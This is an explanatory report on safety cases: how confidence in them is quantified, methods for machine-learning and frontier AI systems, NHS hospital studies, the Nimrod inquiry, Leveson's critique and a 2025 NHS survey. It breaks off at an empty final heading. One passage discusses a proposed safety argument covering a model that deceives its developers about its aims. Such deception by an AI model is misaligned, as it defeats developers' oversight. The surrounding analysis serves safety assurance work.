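People deciding whether to deploy a system naturally want to know how likely the top claim is to be true. One approach is to estimate confidence in each sub-claim and combine the estimates. If a claim needs n independent sub-claims to be true, confidence in it is at least

c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

where c₁ is the confidence in the first sub-claim, and so on. If the sub-claims may be related, a more cautious method adds up the doubts, where doubt is 1 minus confidence. The allergy argument needs its four sub-claims and its side-claim. With 95% confidence in each, the first method gives 77% for the top claim and the second gives 75%.

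Barrett and colleagues applied both methods to part of a safety case for a general-purpose AI model, an argument that the model could not give dangerous help to cyberattackers. The part had only seven components, but reaching 95% confidence overall required 99.3% confidence in each. They doubt that anyone could justify such high confidence, especially in claims about the future, and a full safety case has many more components. They still found the exercise worthwhile because making the estimates improved the argument.

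Bloomfield and Rushby, who had proposed both calculations, withdrew them for general use in December 2025. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they explain that the results are always very low at the top of a large argument and hardly depend on the argument's content. Suppose the practices support the 10% figure with both an audit and a training exercise, and are 90% confident that each would have exposed a higher miss rate. Multiplying the two confidence levels gives 81%, so the second study appears to have reduced their confidence. But if the two studies' weaknesses are independent, the chance that both would have failed to expose a higher rate is 1%. Even without assuming independence, confidence should be at least 90%.

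Their new method therefore combines estimates differently depending on why an argument has several sub-claims. Sub-claims that address the same concern in different ways can strengthen each other, while sub-claims that cover different parts of the problem cannot. The assessor combines the estimates only after checking the logic and dealing with the defeaters.

Other researchers object to quantifying confidence in safety arguments at all. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA report, reviewed twelve proposals and found examples in which nine of them gave implausible answers. For two of the other three, the published papers had no worked example to adapt. Some techniques concealed missing or contrary evidence. For example, suppose a method averages confidence across hazards. If an author is 95% confident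 of having controlled each of 20 hazards and has no evidence on the 21st, the average is still about 90%.

Graydon and Holloway also found very little testing of the techniques. One team compared its method with the judgements of 31 master's students, and another asked 21 safety experts for their opinions. Most proposals came with a single worked example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway wanted controlled experiments or historical studies before anyone used such numbers to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

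Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their new method avoids the known counterexamples. That removes one objection, but it does not show that arguments rated at 95% are right 95% of the time. They acknowledge that numbers can mislead. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded, managers relied on unjustifiably precise risk estimates while engineers had serious worries about seals in cold weather. Words can mislead too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, American decision makers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently.

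Both sides could agree that the practices should use confidence estimates to find weak spots. If the group is 95% confident in its omission rate and 50% confident in its doctors' checks, it can see where to spend money next, even if neither figure is exact. A calculated result above 90% is a much more doubtful reason to put the scribe into use, since it depends on estimates that the scribe's supporters may have supplied.

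### Methods made for AI

A safety case for conventional software can refer to a specification of what the program should do in each situation. Developers of machine-learning systems train a model on examples and find out much of what it can do by testing it afterwards. Researchers have therefore developed methods for deciding what a safety case for such a system needs to cover.

The University of York's method for machine-learning components, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), has six stages. The author scopes the argument, sets safety requirements for the component, justifies the data, justifies the training, verifies the trained model, and examines how it behaves in the larger system. Each stage comes with an argument pattern, a partly written argument that the author completes with details of the product. The journal article *Safety Assurance of Machine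 Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents the method.

The scribe's safety requirement might be to omit no more than 3% of new drug allergies. At the data stage, the author would have to show that the recordings included regional accents, brand names of drugs, and allergies that patients mentioned as an afterthought. Meeting the 3% requirement on clear speech from actors would not be enough.

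Health regulators had written their rules for software that follows fixed instructions, so Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) examined whether AMLAS suited health care. They consulted companies that make machine-learning products, saw clear value in the method, and suggested extra guidance for the sector. NHS Digital, which then ran the health service's national IT, published this guidance as *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*.

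AMLAS suits a component that a company trained for one purpose. A modern scribe often uses a general-purpose language model, and the scribe's maker may know little about the data that went into it. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, fit such models into a wider structure. "BIG" stands for balanced, integrated and grounded, and the structure has four parts:

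- an ethics argument, which weighs safety against other values such as privacy and fairness;
- a system safety argument about hazards and controls in the setting where people use the AI;
- an argument for any model trained for a specific purpose, for which authors can use AMLAS;
- an argument for any general-purpose model, covering its dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them.

Habli and colleagues want claims in one part of a safety case to inform the other parts. In their example of software that recommends treatment for sepsis, doctors identify the danger of giving a drug that raises blood pressure to a patient whose blood pressure is already high. Developers then penalise the model during training for recommending the drug to such patients. For the scribe, the clinicians' check belongs in the system argument. The ethics argument would cover whether an overall omission rate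 of 3% includes a much higher rate for patients with strong accents, who would then bear most of the risk.

Lee and colleagues catalogue components that authors can use to build an argument. They describe three types of claim, based on assertions, constraints or capabilities, and five types of argument: demonstrative, comparative, causal, risk-based and normative. They list seven families of evidence, including experiments, expert judgement, formal proof and data from real use. The types can overlap, and reusable templates show how to combine them for recurring problems, such as frequent updates or a lack of agreed right answers.

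A comparative argument might be that the scribe leaves no more allergies out of patients' records than doctors do without it. This would suit the practices, because they wouldn't have to decide in the abstract how many harms are acceptable. Suppose doctors who write their own notes forget 1% of new allergies, or 200 a year. If doctors miss 10% of the scribe's omissions, 60 allergies go unrecorded and the scribe looks much safer than the old way, but if they miss 50%, 300 go unrecorded and it looks more dangerous. The comparison still depends on the clinicians' check, and it needs a reliable figure for how many allergies doctors forget on their own.

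A catalogue makes safety cases easier to write and compare, but it does not ensure that an author chooses the argument the evidence best supports. Lee and colleagues tried their approach on an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts, so its value for clinical products is unproven. More broadly, Habli and colleagues acknowledge a lack of robust evidence on whether safety cases reduce risk.

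### Have safety cases for frontier AI lost their way?

A separate body of work covers safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Feakins and colleagues argue that this work uses the name of an established practice without enough of its methods. Buhl and colleagues, among others, justify safety cases for AI partly by their use in nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues reply that this justification fails unless the people writing about AI also adopt those industries' techniques.

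Their main complaint, that these arguments concentrate on release, also applies to decisions developers make much earlier. For example, a developer could remove information about weapons from the training data, or reject a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to follow. A safety case that begins with the finished model barely covers either choice.

Feakins and colleagues also find a gap in a published template for arguing that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. The template goes from evidence to the claim that the system "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks" with no argument in between. This is a flaw by Assurance 2.0's standards, because tests that find no novel attack do not by themselves show that none is possible.

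Feakins and colleagues also question how this literature defines hazards. One influential proposal concentrates on catastrophes that cause billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths, and they ask whether a flaw in a model's goals is a hazard only when it could do that much harm. For the GP practices, the answer is no, since a flaw that harmed three patients a year would be enough to invalidate their safety case.

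As an alternative, they sketch an argument in GSN about two dangers: a model that deceives its developers about its aims, and a model that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, the argument covers controls during development, at release and afterwards, which illustrates the whole-life approach. But the top goal is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and an argument about two dangers cannot establish that without a further argument that the list is complete.

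Researchers had conceded some of these points before the criticism appeared. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, wrote that nobody yet knew the best way to write safety cases for frontier AI. It called its own template a proof of concept and said that a full case would also cover things like safety culture and staff training. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the whole life of a system. The argument for safety cases also rests only partly on their record in other industries. Buhl and colleagues argue that writing out the reasoning helps developers and outsiders find weaknesses in a risk assessment, which could be true even if the methods differ from those of the nuclear industry.

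A better defence of the frontier AI work is that developers of general-purpose models cannot fully follow the established order. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that such a developer does not know where people will use the model, so the companies that build products with it have to identify most of the hazards. The developer of the scribe's language model could hardly be expected to list a missing penicillin allergy as a hazard. Testing for dangerous capabilities before release is a reasonable response to that uncertainty. But the developer controls the training data and model design whatever the eventual use, so Feakins and colleagues are right to ask for an argument about those choices.

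## Interviews, document reviews and accident inquiries: whether safety cases work

A hospital that writes a safety case uses staff time that could have gone into fixing faults or looking after patients. This is worthwhile if it leads people to find and remove dangers they would otherwise have missed. Researchers have looked for that effect by interviewing people who wrote safety cases and by reading the safety cases themselves. One major inquiry also examined a safety case after 14 people died.

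### Nine hospitals write safety cases

Liberati, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?*, studied the first documented attempt to write safety cases for clinical pathways, the steps through which patients receive a particular kind of care. The attempt was part of Safer Clinical Systems, a programme that a team at Warwick University developed and the Health Foundation funded. Eight NHS hospital sites, seven in England and one in Scotland, took part from 2011 to 2014. Five of them continued until 2016, along with one new site.

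One team worked on medication for Parkinson's patients as they moved between their GP and the hospital. Others worked on recognising sepsis in the emergency department or on handovers between daytime and out-of-hours staff. *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, a related study, describes the method. Each team defined its pathway, used engineering tools to look for hazards, chose and introduced measures against them, and tracked the results.

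At the end, each team had to write a safety case. It was supposed to include a "safety claim" about how safe the pathway now was and a "confidence argument" explaining how the risks had become as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The intended readers were the hospital's own executives and board. Offshore, HSE accepts or rejects safety cases, but no regulator had that role here.

Liberati and colleagues conducted 143 interviews, 128 with team members and programme leaders and 15 with senior hospital leaders. They also analysed 13 safety cases. There should have been 14, but one site struggled with the programme and never produced its document.

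| Contents of the safety cases | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pages, including summary and appendices | 43 | 14 to 360 |
| Pages, main text only | 20 | 14 to 40 |
| Hazards or ways the pathway could fail | 22 | 5 to 99 |
| Hazards rated high-risk | 7.5 | 4 to 36 |
| Measures chosen against them | 7 | 2 to 40 |

The teams found the work slow and difficult, but most came to value it. By mapping a pathway step by step, they learned things they had not learned from incident reports. One participant described working in a hospital for years without realising what some colleagues did. Some senior leaders were less impressed and asked what a safety case added to the risk register they already kept.

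The 13 finished documents described dangers much better than they argued for safety. None made an unambiguous safety claim supported by a strong confidence argument, and none explicitly discussed whether risks were as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Some teams listed what they had done instead of stating how safe the pathway had become. Others compared the risk from each hazard before and after their changes but made no claim about the pathway as a whole, although patients are exposed to all of its hazards. Some reported improvements that statistical analysis did not always support. The team that found 99 ways for its pathway to fail wrote that reliability was still unacceptably low and that the pathway needed radical redesign.

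Lack of skill is one explanation. Trained safety engineers do this work in the industries that developed these methods, whereas the hospital teams were mostly learning it alongside their other duties. But some of the pathways may not have been safe enough, in which case the teams were right not to claim that they were. A strict reader might call such a document a risk assessment rather than a safety case, but it is still more useful to a board than a confident, false claim of safety.

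### Hazards that staff could not fix

The teams could deal with some hazards themselves, such as unclear responsibilities or poor communication between colleagues. Every site also found problems beyond its team's control, including staffing levels. Hospital boards could not solve all of these either, because getting patients discharged on time or making different IT systems exchange data requires cooperation from other organisations.

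Teams without the power to remove a hazard often fell back on training or new procedures, which are weaker because they depend on busy people remembering them. Researchers watching one meeting noted that staff did not write down some changes they knew were impossible. Anyone who later read that team's safety case could not have told whether the team had never thought of a change or had wanted it and given up. Other teams used the safety case to ask for help, and one told its board plainly that its processes were unsafe.

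Boards then had to choose between preventing predicted harm and preventing harm that was already happening. Suppose a hospital has £200,000 to spend. A safety case identifies a confusing handover that could kill a patient but never has. Falls on another ward have injured four people this year. Several leaders expected the money to go to preventing falls. One compared hospitals to councils that wait for somebody to die on a road before paying for a crossing.

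Another leader had the opposite worry, that a safety case would draw money to a hazard that wasn't hurting anyone while worse problems without a safety case went unfunded. Boards' legal obligation to act on safety risks they are told about makes this more likely. Liberati and colleagues suggest a framework for ranking risks, but warn that the usual risk matrices, which score likelihood against severity, may be flawed. Even records of existing harm are a poor guide, because hospital staff report so little of it.

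More safety cases might not help. A hospital has hundreds of connected pathways, and one leader predicted that nobody would read hundreds of documents. Another worried that a safety case might reach the media without the explanation it needed, but insisted that the board was open and transparent.

The study is good evidence about what writing a safety case is like and what hospitals do with it. The data on care and outcomes were too poor to show whether patients became safer. The study also cannot show what hospitals would do if a regulator were reading their safety cases. Executives who feared losing permission to operate might pay to address hazards they could otherwise defer, or they might press their staff for a more reassuring document.

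The Health Foundation funded both the programme and its evaluation, though the findings are not flattering. Sujan and Habli, who had both been part of the Safer Clinical Systems team, argue in *Changing the patient safety mindset* (2023) that safety cases would still be a valuable addition to patient safety work. An earlier review of several industries by Sujan and others, cited by Liberati and colleagues, concluded that health care organisations could benefit from using safety cases to understand and explain their current risks. The 13 documents served that purpose fairly well.

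### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave examined in *The Nimrod Review* (2009), his independent inquiry into the wider causes of the loss.

The defence company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up the safety case. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the *London Review of Books*, quotes Haddon-Cave's finding that the work took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000. He called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" that was full of errors and missed the key dangers.

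He blamed much of this on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people who were supposed to look for hazards had treated an apparently good record as proof of safety. Even a perfect record would not have justified that. If we treat each year of flying as one trial, 30 years without a fatal fire are compatible with a nearly 10% chance each year that the fleet will have one. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, but aircraft wear out. In *Zen and Safety Cases*, a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed ignoring the aircraft's age among the faults of the safety case.

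His list also included excessive length, obscure language, routine outsourcing to industry, too little input from the people who operated the aircraft, and audits that covered only process. He argued that the military's safety case regime had produced a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety.

Haddon-Cave did not conclude that the armed forces should abandon safety cases. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his view that preparing the safety case was the best opportunity to catch the aircraft's serious design flaws. He wrote that, with proper skill and care, its authors would have identified the fire risks and the loss would have been avoided. He made this judgement with hindsight, and a fire hazard is easier to recognise once an aircraft has burned than when it is one of many possible dangers. Still, the authors had four years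 and a brief to look for this kind of catastrophe.

Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", to remind authors that their job was to manage risk, not to assume safety. According to *The folly of 'paper safety'*, a summary by the safety consultancy Risktec, a Risk Case would provide "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP levels". It would also be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". The hospital teams had come close to writing home-grown risk cases, but one submission, at 360 pages, was too long to be document-lite.

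The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to UK MAA's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). In April 2010, the government created the regulator he had asked for, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA). The MAA's manual on air system safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, now has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod example.

### Leveson's criticism

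Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks safety cases have a more basic problem than poor workmanship. In her best-known critique, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011), she argues that they invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion one already holds and to discount the rest. An author who has to show that a system is safe will look for signs of safety, and almost any system has some, even a dangerous one. An honest and hard-working author can therefore still produce a misleading document.

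Leveson would rather have regulators prescribe what developers must do. In an email to a mailing list for safety engineers, she argued that a developer who has to follow a specific process does not select which information to give the regulator, so there is no opportunity for confirmation bias (Leveson, 2014).

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that Leveson's criticisms echo Haddon-Cave's. The Nimrod safety case is a good example of authors assuming their conclusion, but it is not a clean test of her criticisms. Haddon-Cave attributed the failure to "incompetence, complacency and cynicism", and only complacency resembles the bias Leveson describes. An incompetent team could also have missed the fire risk under a prescribed process by carrying it out badly.

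The hospital safety cases fit her prediction poorly. The programme asked the teams for a safety claim, and they responded with long lists of hazards and, in some cases, an admission that the pathway was unsafe. They had reason to be candid, because many hoped that evidence of danger would bring attention and money from senior management. A company seeking permission to sell a product has the opposite motive. The bias may therefore depend less on the document's format than on what its author wants the reader to do. If so, the hospital teams' candour gives little reason to expect the same from the makers of AI tools.

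Engineers disagree about how much the safety case format matters. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult or impossible to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another mailing-list discussion, an engineer replies that some companies present the same case for the same equipment both to civil aerospace certifiers and under safety case regimes, and that he sees no systematic bias under the safety case regimes. Both could be right if other kinds of certification are just as prone to confirmation bias.

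Prescriptive rules shift the judgement about what is safe to whoever writes them. Peter Wilkinson, whose history of offshore safety cases appeared earlier, points out in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that a rule amounts to a promise that whoever follows it will be safe, which is just as hard to prove as the claims in a safety case. He also questions Leveson's comparison with American nuclear submarines. Detailed rules can cover that fleet because one organisation runs it and it has only a few classes of vessel, whereas offshore installations differ in design, equipment and owner. Digital tools in the NHS are probably closer to the offshore case, because each hospital uses the same software with different record systems and habits.

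### Independent challenge

Wilkinson accepts that confirmation bias is a real danger. He argues that a capable regulator must therefore challenge every safety case rigorously, and he thinks Leveson gives this too little attention. He is not neutral, since he helped to develop the British offshore regime and was the main architect of the Australian regulator. But his argument explains why the same kind of document might work in one industry and fail in another.

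The Nimrod case shows that a nominally independent reviewer is not enough. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* quotes Haddon-Cave's finding that QinetiQ, a defence technology company, had acted as independent adviser on the safety case. The review did not catch the errors in the safety case. A reviewer needs the expertise to spot a missing hazard, time to look for it, and the power to stop the work. Wilkinson emphasises the quality, status and pay of the British and Australian regulators for much the same reason.

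A reviewer who only reads the document also depends on what its author chose to include. Peter Bishop, of the safety consultancy Adelard, described a stronger challenge on the same mailing list. British nuclear regulators require checks by people separate from the supplier, and these checks could in principle "break the claim" that the system is acceptable. In the earlier X-ray example, an independent tester could try to make the software swap two patients' images, and the result would not depend on the maker's opinion of its own product.

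Teams that write safety cases can also record the evidence against their claims, as Assurance 2.0 requires them to do with "defeaters". The team that wrote the Nimrod safety case would then have had to answer the objection that 30 years of flying cannot rule out a rare fire. This would probably have helped a careless team more than a cynical one, so outsiders would still need to add their own objections.

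A contributor to the discussion *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* said the remaining scientific dispute was whether an explicit safety argument strengthens confirmation bias and so makes good review harder. The contributor thought all safety assurance needs strong review, and understood Leveson to believe that strong prescription makes this review take less effort. An experiment could examine that, but whether safety cases prevent accidents is a larger and much harder question.

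### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

Leveson wrote that some industries using safety cases "have experienced much higher accident rates", and gave offshore oil as an example. Wilkinson replies that she cited no source and that published North Sea data do not support her claim. The official figures he points to are a weak rebuttal, because they begin in the late 1990s, several years after the offshore regime began, and so cannot show what changed when it was introduced.

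Even complete figures would be difficult to interpret. Industries that adopt safety cases tend to be dangerous, so comparing them with other industries makes safety cases look harmful. Comparing the same industry before and after adoption is likely to make safety cases look more effective than they are. *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) notes that governments have generally imposed safety cases after a disaster. The years just before adoption are therefore likely to be unusually bad, and some improvement would probably follow whatever the government did.

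Zotov himself cites an estimate by Det Norske Veritas, a company that certifies ships and offshore installations, that avoided accidents in the North Sea saved more than twice the total cost of the safety case regime. The estimate compares actual losses with those expected from past experience. If that past included Piper Alpha, one catastrophe could account for much of the apparent saving. The comparison also counts savings from other improvements of the period, such as better equipment, as savings from safety cases.

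Wilkinson regrets that Leveson did not make more use of a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra on the perceived benefits and drawbacks of the British regime. The review found good support for the view that safety cases improve how companies identify and control hazards. Some organisations had never before thought about their operations in such a structured way. Opinion on whether safety cases improved safety culture was mixed but generally positive, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. A decade later, the hospital staff told Liberati and colleagues something similar about finding hazards. These reports from such different workplaces are the best evidence in favour of safety cases, although they do not show whether safety cases reduce accidents.

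Nobody appears to have run a controlled study of how safety cases affect accidents. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, call the empirical evidence for safety cases weak. This admission is more credible because all three work at the University of York, where researchers developed much of the modern method. They found that the main earlier study of effectiveness, which NASA published in 2017, relied entirely on existing literature and interviews with practitioners. They warn that the field risks a "crisis of legitimacy" without better evidence.

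Researchers testing whether safety cases work have to measure an absence of accidents, the same difficulty that makes safety cases necessary. Suppose one offshore installation in 1,000 has a major accident each year, and safety cases halve that rate. By the formula for comparing two tools, a trial would need about 47,000 installation-years in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 200 installations in each group, that would take about 235 years. Minor injuries are common enough to count, but Wilkinson notes that they do not correlate with major process accidents, so researchers cannot use them as a substitute.

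Habli, Alexander and Hawkins add that safety cases have to be compared with something else the same money could buy. A safety case is very likely to have some effect, because it at least diverts effort from other precautions. The alternatives include a plain hazard log and detailed technical standards for one kind of product. Few companies would pay for safety assurance twice so that researchers could compare the results.

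They therefore propose studying the steps by which a safety case is supposed to prevent harm. In their example, developers of aircraft software would write a structured safety argument, keep a detailed hazard log, or produce the documents that an existing aviation standard requires. Researchers would first compare how well the developers understood and controlled the software's dangers, then review safety reports from five years of operation. A more rigorous argument might plausibly make little difference for a familiar wheel-braking system but reduce safety events for software that steers an unmanned aircraft on the ground. If so, novel AI tools would gain more from safety cases than conventional record systems would.

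Such studies need access to real projects, and Habli, Alexander and Hawkins list the shortage of public safety cases as one reason so little research exists. A simulation would be cheaper. Researchers could build a demonstration version of the X-ray tool with 20 known faults, ask some teams to write a safety case and others to keep only a hazard log, and count the faults each team found. They could also test Leveson's criticism by comparing the teams' working notes with their final documents to see whether any team had found faults and then left them out. Even a good result would not show whether the faults would get fixed, and many of the hospital teams could not get anyone to fix the problems they found.

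## Survey evidence: safety cases in the English NHS

In the English NHS, the company that makes a digital health product should write a safety case for it, and so should every organisation that uses it. In early 2025, researchers asked NHS organisations how many of the products they were using had both safety cases. The organisations that could answer had no record of either for 70% of their products.

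### The two standards

DCB0129 is the standard for makers of health IT, and DCB0160 is the matching standard for organisations that deploy and use it. The NHS introduced them in 2009, and the current versions date from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

Under DCB0129, the maker of the X-ray tool would appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered health or care professional who assesses and signs off clinical risk. From the earliest stage of development, the officer and the engineers would look for hazards, rate each one, choose measures against it and rate the risk that remains. They would keep the results in a hazard log and summarise the argument and evidence in a clinical safety case report. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* also requires the maker to present its findings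 to organisations that may adopt the tool, and to plan how to manage risks from release until it withdraws the tool.

DCB0160 covers similar work by the hospital. *Clinical Risk Management Procedure* (2023) describes how one trust, Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys (TEWV), does this. TEWV cares for people with mental health needs, a learning disability or autism. Its staff examine the supplier's DCB0129 documents, then hold a workshop where people from several disciplines ask structured "what if" questions about the product. They rate the hazards and write the trust's own safety case. The clinical safety officer reviews it and advises whether the system should go live. Afterwards the trust monitors incidents and reviews the safety case when the product or its use changes significantly.

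TEWV does not give its safety officer delivery targets that could conflict, or appear to conflict, with objective advice. But the officer reports unacceptable hazards to the chief clinical information officer and the deputy chief information officer. People in those posts usually want new systems to go live, so the safety officer's independence protects patients only if those two are willing to delay a project.

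The AI and Digital Regulations Service, which advises developers and adopters in health and social care, says the standards cover medical device software only when it is part of a health IT system, such as a drug interaction checker inside an electronic prescribing system. They do not cover stand-alone device software, even in an NHS hospital. They would probably cover the X-ray tool because it reorders the hospital's own reading list. As a medical device, the tool would also need to meet ISO 14971, an international risk management standard, but meeting it would not exempt the maker from DCB0129.

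### Scoring a hazard

Safety officers usually score a hazard by looking up its likelihood and severity in a matrix. This one comes from the published safety case report for the NHS's *Core Information Standard*, which sets out the information that care records should share.

| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
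| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

"Minor" covers a brief, slight injury or upset to one patient. "Major" includes the death or permanent incapacity of one patient, and "catastrophic" means the same for several. The score determines what has to happen next:

- **4 or 5:** The risk is unacceptable, and somebody must eliminate or reduce it.
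- **3:** The risk is undesirable, and acceptable only when reducing it further is impractical.
- **2:** The risk is tolerable if reducing it further would cost more than the benefit.
- **1:** The risk is acceptable without further action.

Suppose the safety officer for the X-ray tool decides that swapped images could kill one patient, which makes the severity "major", and that this is possible, which makes the likelihood "medium". The score is 3. The maker then adds a program that checks the patient number on every image, and the officer lowers the likelihood to "low", but the score is still 3. It falls to 2 only if the officer judges the remaining chance "negligible or nearly negligible", so a real improvement can leave the score unchanged.

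The rule for a score of 2 is also weaker than ALARP. It lets a hospital refuse any measure whose cost exceeds its benefit, even if the cost is not grossly disproportionate.

A more serious problem is that the likelihood categories have no numbers and no time period. In the earlier example of GP practices with an AI scribe, the group expected omitted allergies to cause 0.6 serious harms a year across a million consultations. If each of those harms is a death or a permanent injury, the severity is "major". The likelihood depends on the period the author has in mind:

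| Period | Chance of at least one serious harm | Likelihood category | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One consultation | Less than 1 in a million | Very low | 2 |
| One year | 45% | Medium | 3 |
| Five years | 95% | Very high | 5 |

The same risk can therefore be rated tolerable, undesirable or unacceptable, depending on the unit. An author who wants approval could choose the consultation as the unit without stating anything false. Readers who see only the score cannot detect this, which is a good reason for safety cases to also give the estimated rate.

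Organisations also differ in how much risk they accept. TEWV accepts low and moderate residual risks, and significant ones if there is evidence they are ALARP. Exceptionally, it accepts a high or very high risk if a clinical risk-benefit analysis justifies it. That exception is reasonable, since a flawed electronic record may still be safer than the paper one it replaces, but it means a finished and approved safety case does not guarantee a low risk.

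### One report from the maker, one from each hospital

A maker can write one DCB0129 safety case and give it to every customer, because the product's design is the same everywhere. Each customer needs its own DCB0160 safety case because its staff, other software and working habits differ. The maker of the X-ray tool can show that the software matches images by patient number, but only the hospital can find out whether its old image archive sometimes drops that number. If ten trusts use the tool, there should be one safety case from the maker and ten from the trusts.

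Software makers can save their customers some of the work. Concentric's *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template* is for hospitals that use its software to record patients' consent to treatment. A hospital adapts the company's hazard log and rates each hazard in light of the controls it already has. A team from several disciplines then repeats the analysis at least once a year. This division of labour is sensible if the hospital rethinks the ratings, but a hurried safety officer could insert the hospital's name and leave everything else unchanged.

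### The 2025 survey

In February and March 2025, Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 197 NHS trusts, including ten ambulance trusts, and 42 integrated care boards, which plan and pay for local services. Public bodies must answer such requests unless they have a legal exemption, which helps get replies even from organisations with embarrassing answers. By June, 204 of the 239 organisations had replied. Thirty-six had initially claimed exemptions, and 13 of those gave at least some data after the researchers challenged them.

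The 178 organisations that could count their digital products reported 14,747 deployments. A deployment is one product in use at one organisation, so a product without a maker's safety case is counted 100 times if 100 trusts use it. Fewer organisations could describe the safety paperwork for their products.

| Safety case reports on record | Deployments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both the maker's and the organisation's own | 1,612 of 9,292 | 17.3% |
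| Only the maker's | 746 of 8,560 | 8.7% |
| Only the organisation's own | 415 of 9,014 | 4.6% |
| Neither | 5,982 of 8,536 | 70.1% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because different sets of organisations answered each question.

The widely repeated figure of more than 10,000 unassured deployments is an extrapolation. The organisations reported 5,982, and Oskrochi and colleagues estimated 10,470 in total by assuming that the remaining deployments followed the same pattern. Applying 70.1% to all 14,747 deployments gives about 10,300, while their figure corresponds to 71%, but the difference hardly matters.

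The assumption about deployments with an unknown status matters more. The share with neither safety case would be 41% if all of those deployments had at least one, and 81% if none did. Some organisations could not answer because they had no central register of clinical software, and an organisation that cannot list its software is unlikely to have a complete set of safety cases. The true share is therefore probably closer to 81%.

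The published 95% confidence interval for the 70.1% figure, 69.1% to 71.1%, does not include any of this uncertainty. It also treats each deployment as an independent observation, although one organisation accounted for 671 of them, presumably under the same policies.

The median organisation had both safety cases for 25.6% of its deployments. The figure across all deployments was lower, at 17.3%, because organisations with many products tended to have both for a smaller share of them. Thirteen organisations reported both for every deployment. The largest of these had 50 deployments, so full compliance is possible for more than a handful of products. Another 16 organisations had no safety case for any deployment.

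Comparisons between organisations are unreliable because the organisations counted different things. Trusts other than ambulance trusts reported between 3 and 1,115 deployments. One organisation counted only its "five core EPR systems" (electronic patient record systems). A trust with safety cases for five systems scores 100% if it counts only those five, but 2.5% if it counts 200.

Oskrochi and colleagues consider the definition clear. The standards cover any product that "provides electronic information for health and social care purposes", which they take to include software for procurement and clerical work. But they cite later NHS guidance that limits the scope to products that influence or support patients' direct care in real or near real time, and TEWV leaves out systems that do not directly affect the care of individual patients, so the organisations' confusion is partly understandable.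 Some of the unassured deployments may be stock-ordering software, and organisations that counted more narrowly may have left out clinical tools that needed a safety case.

### What a missing safety case means for patients

The survey measured missing documents and has no data on injuries, how many patients each product affected, or how dangerous each product could be. The 70.1% would include a product whose hospital assessed it carefully but failed to file the report, as well as one that no clinician ever checked for hazards.

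Oskrochi and colleagues did not read the safety cases, and they acknowledge that some are barely altered templates, some are out of date after software changes, and some are copied in full from another organisation. The share of deployments with two good safety cases is therefore probably well below 17.3%. Safety officers typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of training, much of it in online modules they complete alone, so many are probably not ready to challenge a supplier's engineers.

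To show that the risks are real, Oskrochi and colleagues list past software failures. In one, an American electronic record system sent referrals and medication orders to the wrong places, with 149 recorded harm events. They also list the breast screening failure as affecting 122,000 women, although the independent review put the number wrongly missed at about 5,000. These examples show that faulty software can go unnoticed for years, but not how often a safety case would have caught the fault.

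Two of the four researchers, Oskrochi and Grimes, declare in the paper that they sell clinical safety services, so they stand to gain if the NHS takes the standards more seriously. The NHS organisations supplied the counts themselves, which limits how far this interest could have affected the results. The interest is a better reason for caution about the researchers' proposals, which include more safety officers and more training. The researchers withheld the combined dataset because the findings could damage organisations' reputations, so anyone checking the totals has to gather the individual replies from each organisation's website.

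Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance* reports that Ben Jeeves, who chairs a council of clinical safety officers, found the results alarming but not surprising.

### Why so few products have both

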